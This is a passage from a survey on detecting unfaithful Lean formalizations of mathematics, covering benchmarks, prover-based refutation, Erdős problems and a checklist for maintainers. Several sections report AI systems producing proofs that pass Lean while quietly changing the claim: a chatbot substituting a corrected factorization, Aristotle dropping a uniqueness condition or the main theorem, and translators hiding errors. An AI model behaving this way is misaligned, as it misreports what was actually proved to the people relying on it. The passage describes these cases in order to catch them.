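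Ax-Prover's proof plan started from the fact that the sum had to be 17. It also included the incorrect claim that the premises were contradictory, though 2, 3, 5 and 7 satisfy all of them. If the premises had been contradictory, the theorem would have been true and Ax-Prover could have proved it.

Breen and colleagues then kept the hypotheses, changed the conclusion to say that the equation is false, and had Ax-Prover prove the new statement (the second formula in the table). The proof shows that no four numbers satisfying the hypotheses add up to 190, but it refutes the original theorem only if four such numbers exist. They do, so the theorem is false. A tool that applied this method automatically would also "refute" vacuous statements, such as the CombiBench problem about periodic words.

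Breen and colleagues present the case as evidence that the system does not blindly try to prove invalid statements. They do not count how many such statements it detected. In their sample, Ax-Prover proved only 26 of the 100 problems that had no earlier proof, and the other 74 may include more false statements.

### FaithformBench: claims that ought to be false

FaithformBench tests systems that translate mathematics into Lean. Cornish and colleagues collected 12,784 steps from correct solutions to problems ranging from school exercises to olympiads, and had the language model GPT-5.2 plant a subtle error in a copy of each step. Eight systems translated both versions into Lean. For each translation that compiled, the smaller, 7B version of the prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 tried to prove the statement and its negation, with a limit of two attempts.

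| Outcome | Correct step | Step with a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | Expected | The translation hides the error |
| Refuted | The translation introduces an error | Expected |
| Inconclusive | No information | No information |

"Inconclusive" means the prover proved neither the statement nor its negation. This includes cases where its output did not compile or it altered the statement.

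Four of the eight systems were specialized translators. The prover refuted relatively few of their translations of correct steps, and the fewest of Goedel's. But on the three hardest of the four problem sets, Goedel's translations of false steps were also the most likely to be provable. Cornish and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of training translators to produce provable statements.

They also calculate, for each translator, the total share of inputs whose translation did not compile, was refuted although the original step was correct, or was proved although the original step was false. This share is a lower bound on unfaithfulness, because a stronger prover could only find more failures. Goedel did best among the specialized systems, but the general-purpose models Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on every problem set, mainly because their translations hid fewer errors.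 The prompt for the general-purpose models told them not to correct mistakes, which may explain part of their advantage.

The planted errors seem to have been real. Three language models classified an average of 97.8% of them as effective, and human annotators who checked 219 items agreed with GPT-5.2's classifications 95.9% of the time. Cornish and colleagues also repeated the test with mechanical changes, such as a different number or operator. Most results moved by only a few percentage points, but for Goedel, roughly 9 to 11 points shifted from "refuted" to "proved" on the harder sets, presumably because cruder errors are easier to notice and correct. A mechanical change can also leave a step true, such as changing "17 is odd" to "13 is odd", and this would also shift results toward "proved".

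Some of the hidden errors involve familiar features of Lean. In one problem, x is a real number with 3ˣ = 5. It follows that 3ˣ⁺² is 45, but the altered step gives 51. The translator Kimina made x a natural number:

```
theorem powers (x : ℕ) (h : 3 ^ x = 5) : 3 ^ (x + 2) = 51
```

No natural number satisfies the hypothesis, so the theorem is vacuously true. In another case, the altered step wrongly factored n² + 5n + 4 as (n + 2)(n + 3) in a denominator. The model Qwen Plus stated the equation for natural numbers, where 1 divided by anything larger than 1 rounds down to 0, so both sides are 0.

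Trying to disprove these translations would never expose them, because they are true. Planting an error does expose them, because a faithful translation would then be false and should have no proof. If the problem had used 45 instead of 51, the proof of the vacuous theorem about powers would have looked like a success.

The method depends on knowing beforehand which claims are true, so it can't check the statement of an open problem directly. It can also miss unfaithful translations. Cornish and colleagues point out that a translator that wrote "0 = 0" for every correct step and "0 = 1" for every incorrect one would get a perfect score.

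### The filter in DeepSeek-Prover

To create training data for a prover, Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Prover*, used a language model to translate 869,659 contest and textbook problems into Lean. They discarded translations that the same model rated fair or poor. They also discarded a statement if the model could prove `False` from its hypotheses. These two filters left 712,073 statements, about 18% fewer than the original problems, but the paper does not give a separate figure for each filter.

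At least 20% of the remaining statements were incorrect. To avoid wasting computing time on them, Xin and colleagues searched for proofs of each statement and its negation in parallel, and stopped when either search succeeded. The negations of refuted statements are true theorems, so they can also serve as training data. The purpose was to obtain valid proofs, not faithful translations, so they do not report what share of statements the negation search eliminated or how many of the rest were faithful.

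One of their examples shows how the two tests complement each other. The problem defines D as the determinant of the matrix with rows (a, b, c), (1, 4, 9) and (3, 1, 2), where a, b and c are nonzero, and asks for a proof that D² = 154. The Lean version assumed that the determinant equals the same D for *all* nonzero a, b and c. This is impossible because the determinant is −a + 25b − 11c, which varies with a, b and c, and the model proved `False`.

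Xin and colleagues proposed a corrected version, which claims that D² = 154 for all nonzero a, b and c. Its hypotheses are consistent, but it is false because when a = b = c = 1, the determinant D is 13 and D² is 169. A prover could refute this version with that simple example, whereas the original was vacuously true and could not be refuted.

The paper's appendix also presents three translations as accurate, but two of them prove almost nothing. The first concerns the function f(x) = x³ − ax − 1. It assumes that x is below −1 or above 1 whenever f(x) ≤ 0, and concludes that a = 3. But f(0) = −1 for every a, so the assumption always fails at x = 0. The search for contradictory hypotheses could not detect this because the assumption comes after the colon, in the part of the statement that the search replaces with `False`.

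The second has a misplaced condition. In outline, it claims that for every n ≥ 2 there is a k for which, if a certain equation holds, there is an m such that

```
F m = (n - 1) * n / 2 → m = k
```

Choosing m = k makes this true whatever F is. Xin and colleagues describe the translation as "semantically faithful and effective", and their prover proved it in two lines. An attempt to refute either statement would have failed, but the easy proofs were a clue that both were stated wrongly.

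### What experts found after the filter in FormalMATH

*FormalMATH* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports what people found after a refutation filter had run. Several language models first compared machine translations of contest and undergraduate problems with the originals, and about a third of the translations passed. A prover then tried to prove the negation of each one that passed. In one case, the Lean version gave 6, 9 and 15 as the only solutions of a problem, and the prover showed that 7 also met the stated condition. Refutation removed 1.6% of all translations.

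Twelve experts at the level of International Mathematical Olympiad medalists then reviewed the remaining translations. They kept 72% and rejected the other 28%, or about 8.4% of all the translations. The experts therefore rejected about five statements for every one that refutation had removed.

We can't infer from this ratio how many false statements the prover missed, because some of the rejected statements were presumably true but unfaithful. The language models had also already removed many bad translations, probably including the most obviously false ones. And the prover was weak by current standards. Yu and colleagues give DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 as an example, and its best version proved only about 10% of the finished benchmark with 32 attempts per problem.

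Some omissions leave a statement true and no weaker. Yu and colleagues criticize a Lean translation of a problem about points A, B, C and D that lie on a circle in that order. Given AB/BC = DA/CD, AC = 3 and BD = BC = 4, the task is to show that AD = 3/2. The translation leaves out the order of the points, which they call a critical omission.

The theorem is true without the omitted condition. By Ptolemy's theorem, one of the three products AB · CD, BC · DA and AC · BD equals the sum of the other two. The given ratio makes the first two equal, and the third is 12, so only the third can be the sum. Then BC · DA = 6, and AD = 6/4 = 3/2. No prover could refute this translation, because the omitted condition follows from the others.

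### True statements and weak provers

Even a prover that could refute every false statement would miss many unfaithful ones. *Ground False* reports an audit of 367 statements from the undergraduate benchmark ProofNet. The audit found 104 false statements and another 100 that were unfaithful but not false, so refutation could have exposed at most 51% of the errors. The proportion of unfaithful statements depends heavily on how a benchmark was built, and ranged from 4.8% to 60% across six others checked with the same method.

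A statement's truth is a particularly poor guide to its faithfulness when a language model wrote it to check an answer. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) examined 314 such statements that a prover had proved. An automatic check classified 73.6% of them as correct and non-trivial, but a manual audit of 45 examples suggested that only about 43% of all the proved statements were faithful. That figure is rough, because the audit was small and had a single annotator. For a problem whose answer is 129, one Lean statement claimed only that some number is greater than 125 and equal to 129, which is true and so cannot be refuted.

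An inconclusive result can also mean that the statement is false but was too hard for the prover to refute. AlphaProof, for example, could not refute most wrong answers to the hardest Olympiad problem. A team that reports no refutations should therefore name the prover and say how long it searched. Running the same prover on statements known to be false also helps show whether it would have found an error.

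Sometimes a failed proof is worth investigating anyway. A researcher working with Ax-Prover was formalizing a published theorem in cryptography about the "branch number" of a matrix, a measure of how well a cipher mixes its input. The system could not verify a step in the published proof that takes the minimum over a set of vectors, and Breen and colleagues found that the set can be empty. It is empty for the identity matrix, because its vectors would need to have more than a certain number of nonzero entries and also at most that number. The theorem was correct, but Mathlib's usual minimum for a set of natural numbers is 0 when the set is empty, so a literal translation of the step would have been false, with the identity matrix as a counterexample.

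### When a refutation may be a discovery

If a theorem already has an accepted proof, a refutation of its Lean version almost certainly means there is a mistake in the statement. The seven papers in which Browning and colleagues found missing assumptions are examples. If the theorem is instead an open conjecture, the intended claim may be false. No single test distinguishes a misstatement from a false conjecture, but several questions help.

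A reviewer can first check whether the counterexample still works on paper by translating it into ordinary mathematics and testing it against the informal problem without Lean's conventions. If it depends on 1/0 = 0 or on truncated subtraction, the error is in the Lean code. If it works on paper but no specialist would accept it, the informal text probably omits a convention.

Counterexamples such as zero, one, the empty set and a graph with a single point are suspicious, because authors often exclude these cases without saying so. Excluding such a case and running the prover again is easy. If the refutation disappears, it was probably an artefact of the formal statement, as with problem 58 on Ben Green's list, where the case N = 1 refuted a claim meant for large N. If the prover finds a new counterexample after every reasonable exclusion, the conjecture itself is in doubt.

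The size of a counterexample is informative only relative to how far people have searched. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and computers have confirmed it beyond 10¹⁸. A refutation at 2 would mean that someone had left out "greater than 2", and a refutation at any other small number would also have to come from an error. Genuine counterexamples are often too large to find by hand. George Pólya conjectured that, for any number above 1, at least half of the positive integers up to that number have an odd number of prime factors, counted with repetition. The smallest counterexample is 906,150,257.

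But a small counterexample can be genuine if nobody has looked in the right place. Leonhard Euler conjectured that a fifth power is never the sum of fewer than five positive fifth powers. In 1966, Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found that

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

The numbers are small, but none is a degenerate case, and anyone can check the equation without knowing Lean's definitions. When few people have searched for a counterexample, finding a small one is even weaker evidence that the theorem was stated wrongly.

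Refuting a conjecture that a certain object exists means proving that no such object does. This takes a general argument, so a reviewer has no counterexample to inspect. The reviewer has to check which conditions the argument uses and whether it would still work if the wording changed slightly. The argument against the faulty version of Erdős problem 918, for example, failed after such a change.

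A counterexample can pass all these checks without answering the intended question, as with the set that refuted one reading of Erdős problem 741.

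## How much an easy proof shows: the cases compared

Most of the cases so far became known because something was wrong with the statement, so they cannot show how often an easy proof is of a correctly stated theorem. In 2026, several well-known problems turned out to have short solutions even though they were stated correctly. In another project, a prover settled hundreds of wrong or incomplete statements, and the proofs did not look unusual.

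### Short solutions to correctly stated problems

Erdős problem 119 is about an infinite sequence of points z₁, z₂, … on the unit circle in the complex plane. Let Mₙ be the largest absolute value that the product (z − z₁)(z − z₂)…(z − zₙ) takes on the circle. In 1991 József Beck proved that, for some c > 0, the largest of M₁, …, Mₙ exceeds nᶜ. His paper fills more than forty pages of the *Annals of Mathematics*. Erdős had also asked whether the sum of M₁, …, Mₙ exceeds n¹⁺ᶜ for all large n, which means that their average exceeds nᶜ. primereboot's copy of the problem, from January 2026, lists this question as apparently still open. A proof from July 2026 takes about one page. Since an average is never larger than the largest term, this proof also gives Beck's theorem.

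Problem 1196 had received more attention. A set of whole numbers above 1 is primitive if none of them divides another. In 1966 Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if all members of a primitive set are at least x, then the sum of 1/(n log n) over its members n is at most 1 plus an error that vanishes as x grows. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that Liam Price, who has no advanced mathematical training, got a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro with a single prompt. *Creative solution*, from heise online, reports that the proof has since been verified in Lean.

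*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) developed the method further. The main idea is to start with a huge random number and keep dividing it by prime powers. If the current number is n, the next divisor is pʲ with probability log p/log n, for each prime power pʲ that divides n. These probabilities add up to 1. For n = 12, the choices are 2, 4 and 3, and log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12. With a suitable random start, the resulting chain passes through any given large n with probability about 1/(n log n). Every number in the chain divides all the earlier ones, so the chain contains at most one member of any primitive set. The expected number of members it contains is therefore at most 1, and this number is roughly the sum in the conjecture.

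Alexeev and colleagues think mathematicians had overlooked this method since a 1935 paper by Erdős. In the dispute over problem 124, James Hanson argued that everybody might miss a short proof of a famous theorem, and problem 1196 comes close to being an example.

The Jacobian conjecture, a third case, says that a polynomial map from n complex variables to n complex variables has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. This determinant measures how the map stretches volume near each point. On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge presented an explicit counterexample in three variables, found with Claude Fable 5. Anyone can check such a counterexample by differentiating three polynomials, expanding a determinant and evaluating the map at two points that have the same image. Adding variables that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension.

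This check needs only routine algebra, so a reviewer who saw only the Lean proof might have suspected an error in the statement. *Formal Conjectures* reports that the library contained a Lean statement of the conjecture before the announcement, so nobody could have adapted the statement to the result. It also reports that a formal proof later confirmed the counterexample to that version. The calculation can also be repeated on paper, without relying on Lean's conventions.

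### Real refutations in FrontierMath Erdős

Adamczewski and Bloom chose the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős because a human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. They gave a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra further attempts outside the benchmark, some with larger budgets. Across all attempts, it resolved five of the conjectures.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
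|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuted | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Refuted | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of n whole numbers between 1 and N in which no two subsets have the same sum. The powers of 2 up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ have this property, but the largest number can be slightly smaller. For n = 4, the numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work, and the largest is 7 instead of 8. Erdős conjectured that N is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that no such fraction exists.

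A careless Lean version could have allowed N = 0, which would have made it much easier to refute. The empty set would qualify, and 0 is less than every positive fraction of 2⁰ = 1. The actual refutation constructs arbitrarily large sets, so it would still work if any number of small cases were excluded.

Problem 74 is about graphs that are almost bipartite, meaning that two colours are almost enough for them. Let f(n) be any function that tends to infinity, however slowly. The conjecture was that some graph needs infinitely many colours even though deleting at most f(n) edges is enough to make any n-vertex part of it bipartite. GPT-6 Astra found a function f that grows so slowly that three colours are always enough. If a formalizer had forgotten to require that f tends to infinity, the function that is always 0 would have refuted the statement immediately. Every finite part of the graph would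 then be bipartite, so the graph would contain no odd cycle and two colours would be enough. A reviewer therefore has to check that the f in the refutation tends to infinity. It does, and the argument appears to work for f(n) of about log n/log log n.

The six refutations of problem 74 also show that cost is an unreliable measure of ease. The most expensive one cost almost six times as much as the cheapest, even though the same model produced both. A maintainer who investigated only proofs that cost less than $50 would have questioned the statement after only one of the six attempts.

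Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, is that a graph with n vertices and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k vertices. Adamczewski and Bloom call its proof "surprisingly short and elegant". The proof adds up the number of neighbours of the first vertex over all orderings of the graph's vertices. If the graph has m edges, the total is 2m(n − 1)!, because each vertex comes first in (n − 1)! orderings and the numbers of neighbours add up to 2m. For a given tree, an induction shows that this total is at most (k − 2)n! plus the number of times the tree appears in a certain position. If the tree never appears, then 2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!, so m is at most (k − 2)n/2.

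Neither of the two details in the statement that might seem to explain the short proof made the problem easier. The usual condition that n is at least k is unnecessary, because a graph with fewer than k vertices cannot have the required number of edges. The one-line description in the benchmark's list requires at least (k − 2)n/2 + 1 edges, which is one more than necessary when (k − 2)n is odd. With three vertices and a path through all of them, it requires three edges although two are enough. But the counting argument also proves the stronger version, which requires only the smaller number of edges.

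### Wrong statements without a warning

*From 67% to 97%* (igorrivin, 2026) reports a study in which Aristotle wrote both the Lean statements and the proofs for 823 exercises from *Problems and Theorems in Analysis*, a collection by George Pólya and Gábor Szegő. Aristotle produced a complete proof that Lean accepted for 97.6% of the exercises, but only 67.3% of the formalizations were correct.

One exercise is to prove that, with the weights 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on and both pans of a balance, there is exactly one way to weigh an object of any positive whole-number weight. An object of weight 5, for example, goes on one pan with the 3 and the 1, and the 9 goes on the other. Aristotle proved that there is always a way but left out the claim that it is the only one. In two other examples, it proved lemmas but never stated the main theorem.

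Aristotle proved about 803 of the exercises, and about 269 of the formalizations were wrong. Even if all 20 or so failures were among the wrong ones, Aristotle still proved about 249 of them, or 93%. It proved between 96% and 100% of the correct ones. A proof from Aristotle was therefore almost no evidence that a statement was right or wrong. igorrivin was advertising a competing system, which is a reason for caution about the exact error rate, but the conclusion would be the same with half as many errors.

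Like the miniF2F problems, the exercises were too easy for a quick proof to raise suspicion. Other checks would have caught some of the errors. If someone had written the statements beforehand, Comparator would have rejected the two submissions without a main theorem.

### Navier–Stokes: a hard proof and a disputed problem

In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up" by reaching infinite speed in finite time. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a large swarm of AI agents produced the Lean version, which has about 230,000 lines. The proof was far from easy, but two arguments still followed about whether it proved the right thing.

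In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the Lean proof with OpenAI's written paper and found that the two often use different arguments. For example, for a function F on a two-dimensional torus and a differential operator N, a lemma in OpenAI's paper bounds the first m derivatives of N⁻¹F using m + 4 derivatives of F, whereas the closest Lean lemma uses m + 5.

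The difference comes from an infinite sum over pairs of whole-number frequencies k. Inverting N can multiply the part of F with frequency k by about |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to |k|ᵐ more. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its part at frequency k is at most about 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴, so the terms of the sum shrink like 1/|k|³, which is fast enough for the sum to converge in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses one more derivative, so its terms shrink like 1/|k|⁴. The function has derivatives of every order, so both lemmas give a finite bound, but Lean has not verified the paper's stronger lemma. The paper and the Lean version also have different bounds on the fluid's pressure, with different proofs.

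Bastounis and colleagues use a small example to show why such differences arise. They gave a chatbot a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the polynomial equals 1 there. The chatbot returned a Lean proof with the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)². Lean accepted this proof, but the written proof was still wrong. An AI system that only has to produce an accepted proof may replace any step it cannot formalize.

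They therefore object to using the Lean proof as evidence for the written one. They accept that the Lean theorem is correct and do not claim that OpenAI's paper contains an error. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes the dispute as one about whether the formal *statement* captures the informal one, but their comparison concerns lemmas and proofs. OpenAI also did not write the main statement. According to *Formal Conjectures*, it is the library's own version, with changes only to the imports, attributes, namespace and notation.

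The other argument was about whether OpenAI had solved the intended problem. Charles Fefferman's official description for the Clay Mathematics Institute lists four alternative statements to prove, and OpenAI proved the two that allow an external force on the fluid. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts had in mind a fluid without such a force. Diego Córdoba, who had worked on the version with a force, considered that version natural because all known fluids are subject to some force. But the force in OpenAI's proof is highly contrived, and within two weeks three mathematicians showed that the blowup disappears without it.

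As with Erdős problem 728, the literal problem differed from the one that interested specialists. But here the literal version was also very hard, so the effort a prover needed could not have revealed the difference. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that formalizing and verifying the argument took 17 hours, which is short for 230,000 lines but does not show whether the problem should allow an external force. In November 2026 Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blowup without an external force, with a Lean library of about 600,000 lines.

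### The cases side by side

The table compares the main cases. "Intended problem" means what the author or, failing that, later specialists took the problem to be.

| Case | Where the error lay | What exposed it | Who noticed | Intended problem solved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős 124 | Erdős's later collections pose an easier version | Short proof | Bloom | No |
| Erdős 480 | Lean code, probably a wrong subscript | Trivial proof | Not recorded | Yes, in 1984 |
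| Erdős 728 | The 1975 paper lacks an upper bound | Trivial examples | Participants in the website's forum | Yes, in January 2026 |
| Erdős 918 | The 1969 paper omits "at most" | Trivial proofs | A website commenter, and the library's maintainers after an AlphaProof run | Listed as open |
| Erdős 741(i) | "Density" has several meanings | Refutation | Bloom | Yes, for upper density |
| Green 57 | Real values instead of complex ones | The author's reply | Green | Yes, refuted |
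| Sum of four primes | Lean code lists digits as primes | Failed proof attempt | Breen and colleagues | Yes, a contest problem |
| Periodic word | Lean hypothesis includes period 0 | Contradictory hypotheses | Ammanamanchi and colleagues | Yes, a contest problem |
| Zeros of the Fresnel integral | Lean hypotheses order the zeros wrongly | Review of an accepted proof | A reviewer | Not reported |
| Gödel's argument | Definition lacks a clause | Contradiction found by LEO-II | Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo | Yes, in Scott's version |
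| Navier–Stokes | Official text allows a force | Experts' objections | Specialists in fluid dynamics | Proof released in November 2026 |

For the first four problems, a trivial or short solution made people suspect that the statement was wrong. In three of these, the Lean code followed some version of the informal text, so correcting the statement required consulting old papers or judging what Erdős meant. The prover's output was a reason to look at those papers but did not indicate which version to prefer.

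An easy proof of the wrong version is also weak evidence of how hard the right one is. The literal version of problem 728 had a one-line answer, and an AI system solved the intended version within days of the first attempt. But the harder version of problem 124 is still open.

We can't count rows to find out how well the tests work, because the table includes only errors that somebody found and wrote about.

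### How far an easy proof should change one's mind

To estimate how often an easy proof indicates an error, we need to know how often unfaithful statements have easy proofs and how often faithful ones do. The audit of Formal Conjectures gives a rough figure for unfaithful statements. It found 14 among 100, and at most two of those 14 were open to a trivial shortcut. There is no good figure for faithful statements, so suppose first that 1% of them have equally easy proofs. A library of 10,000 statements would then look like this:

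| | Easy proof | No easy proof | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | 200 | 1,200 | 1,400 |
| Faithful | 86 | 8,514 | 8,600 |

Of the 286 statements with easy proofs, 200 are unfaithful, so an easy proof raises the chance that a statement is unfaithful from 14% to about 70%. If 5% of faithful statements had easy proofs instead of 1%, there would be 430 faithful statements with easy proofs, and the chance would rise to only about 32%.

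The absence of an easy proof is much less informative. In the table, 1,200 of the 9,714 statements without one are unfaithful, so the chance of an error falls only from 14% to about 12%. A maintainer who reads only the statements with easy proofs misses 1,200 of the 1,400 errors.

Even if a prover also refuted the four unprovable statements in the audit, eight of the 14 errors would remain undetected, and a statement that passed both tests would have about a 9% chance of being wrong.

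The numbers are only an illustration. With a sample of 14, the share of unfaithful statements with trivial proofs could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 43%. Even if exactly 1% of faithful statements have easy proofs, the 70% estimate could therefore be anywhere from 23% to 87%.

None of the audited statements was an open problem. Fifty were solved research problems, 34 were tests of definitions, nine were basic facts about new definitions and seven came from textbooks. Tests are supposed to be easy, so an easy proof of one is no reason for suspicion. Statements of open problems may contain more errors than this sample, because no existing proof shows which conditions they need. They may also contain fewer, because reviewers pay more attention to them.

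A maintainer can judge an individual problem better by considering how neglected it is and whether the proof relies on a degenerate case than by applying one rate to the whole library. The proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture is short but does not rely on a degenerate case.

### A testing procedure

The cases suggest doing the cheapest and most conclusive checks first.

1. Write the Lean statement before any prover attempts the problem, and keep it next to the exact text it translates. Rute (2025) recommended such "challenge files" in the Lean community's chat because they fix the target in advance, but warned that the target itself may be misformalized.
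2. Prove a few known facts about every new definition, including its values at 0 and 1.
3. Try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses, first with `omega` and `simp` and then with a prover. If this succeeds and the contradiction is not intentional, the statement is wrong.
4. Try to refute the whole statement, with every variable and hypothesis inside the negation. Start with 0, 1, the empty set and the smallest graphs or groups. If an extreme case refutes an open problem, exclude it and try again.
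5. Try to prove the statement with single standard tactics, and then with a prover on a small, fixed budget.
6. Run the strongest available prover on the statement and its negation. Record the model, the budget and the failures.
7. Examine every proof. Check it with Comparator, replace its goal to test for contradictory hypotheses, and remove the hypotheses one at a time. If the problem is about a particular constant, change the constant.
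8. After any correction, start again from the second step.

The search for contradictions comes before the attempts to prove the statement because a vacuous statement is also provable. A maintainer who already knows about the contradiction doesn't have to work it out from a long proof. In Erdős problem 480, changing the constant would have exposed the error. Correcting only the subscript would have opened a new loophole, so the tests start again after a correction.

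Somebody still has to read the statement even if every test finds nothing. The most useful comparison is with the earliest source and any later paper in which the author repeats the problem. For problems 124 and 918, this comparison identified the version the author probably meant. It also helps to look for words with more than one accepted meaning, such as "density" and "subgraph", because a literal translation may simply use one of those meanings. If the person who posed the problem is alive, a short message to them can replace a lot of interpretation, as it did for Green's problem 57.

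When there is a proof or refutation, the reader also has to find the step that made it possible and judge whether a specialist would accept that step as an answer. A specialist would not accept a period of zero, for example. A cleverly chosen set of integers may be what the problem asks for, or it may answer only one reading of the problem, as with problem 741.

A team that cannot read every statement should begin with the easy proofs and refutations, where errors are most concentrated, and then read a random sample of the rest. Without that sample, it cannot estimate how many errors the provers missed.

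### Whether stronger provers improve the signal

A stronger prover makes some of these tests better and others worse. Trying to refute a known theorem is a test that gets better. A faithful version of a true theorem can't be refuted, so a stronger prover finds more errors without raising more false alarms. The same is true of checking for contradictory hypotheses, except when they are meant to contradict each other as part of a proof by contradiction.

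Easy proofs also produce more false alarms as provers improve. In the calculation above, an easy proof stops being evidence of an error once the prover settles faithful statements as often as unfaithful ones. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30% of the conjectures in OEIS Open. If a prover did equally well on the faithful statements in the audit, it would prove the two trivial unfaithful ones and perhaps 30% of the eight others that are neither trivial nor unprovable. That is about 4.4 of the 14 unfaithful statements, or 31%, so a proof would be almost no evidence of an error.

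An easy proof is still a sign that a theorem may be misstated when the problem is hard enough. A $5 proof of one of the conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős would be suspicious today, but not if the next models routinely solve such problems for $5. Each model and each kind of problem therefore needs its own threshold for "suspiciously cheap", ideally set by testing the model on statements that people have already checked.

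Keeping an old, weak prover is one way to preserve the signal. It will still rarely prove faithfully stated research problems, except when Mathlib gains a theorem that makes one of them easy. If `simp` or a three-minute search settles a famous conjecture, the result is as suspicious as it was before stronger provers existed. The strong prover can meanwhile search for refutations, contradictions, and simpler proofs of theorems whose published proofs are long.

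More successes also mean more statements and proofs for people to inspect. Language models can do some of this reading, and the audits by Browning and colleagues show that they find errors human reviewers missed. But two language models accepted the faulty entry on the Fresnel integral, so their approval does not replace having someone who knows the field compare the statement with its source.
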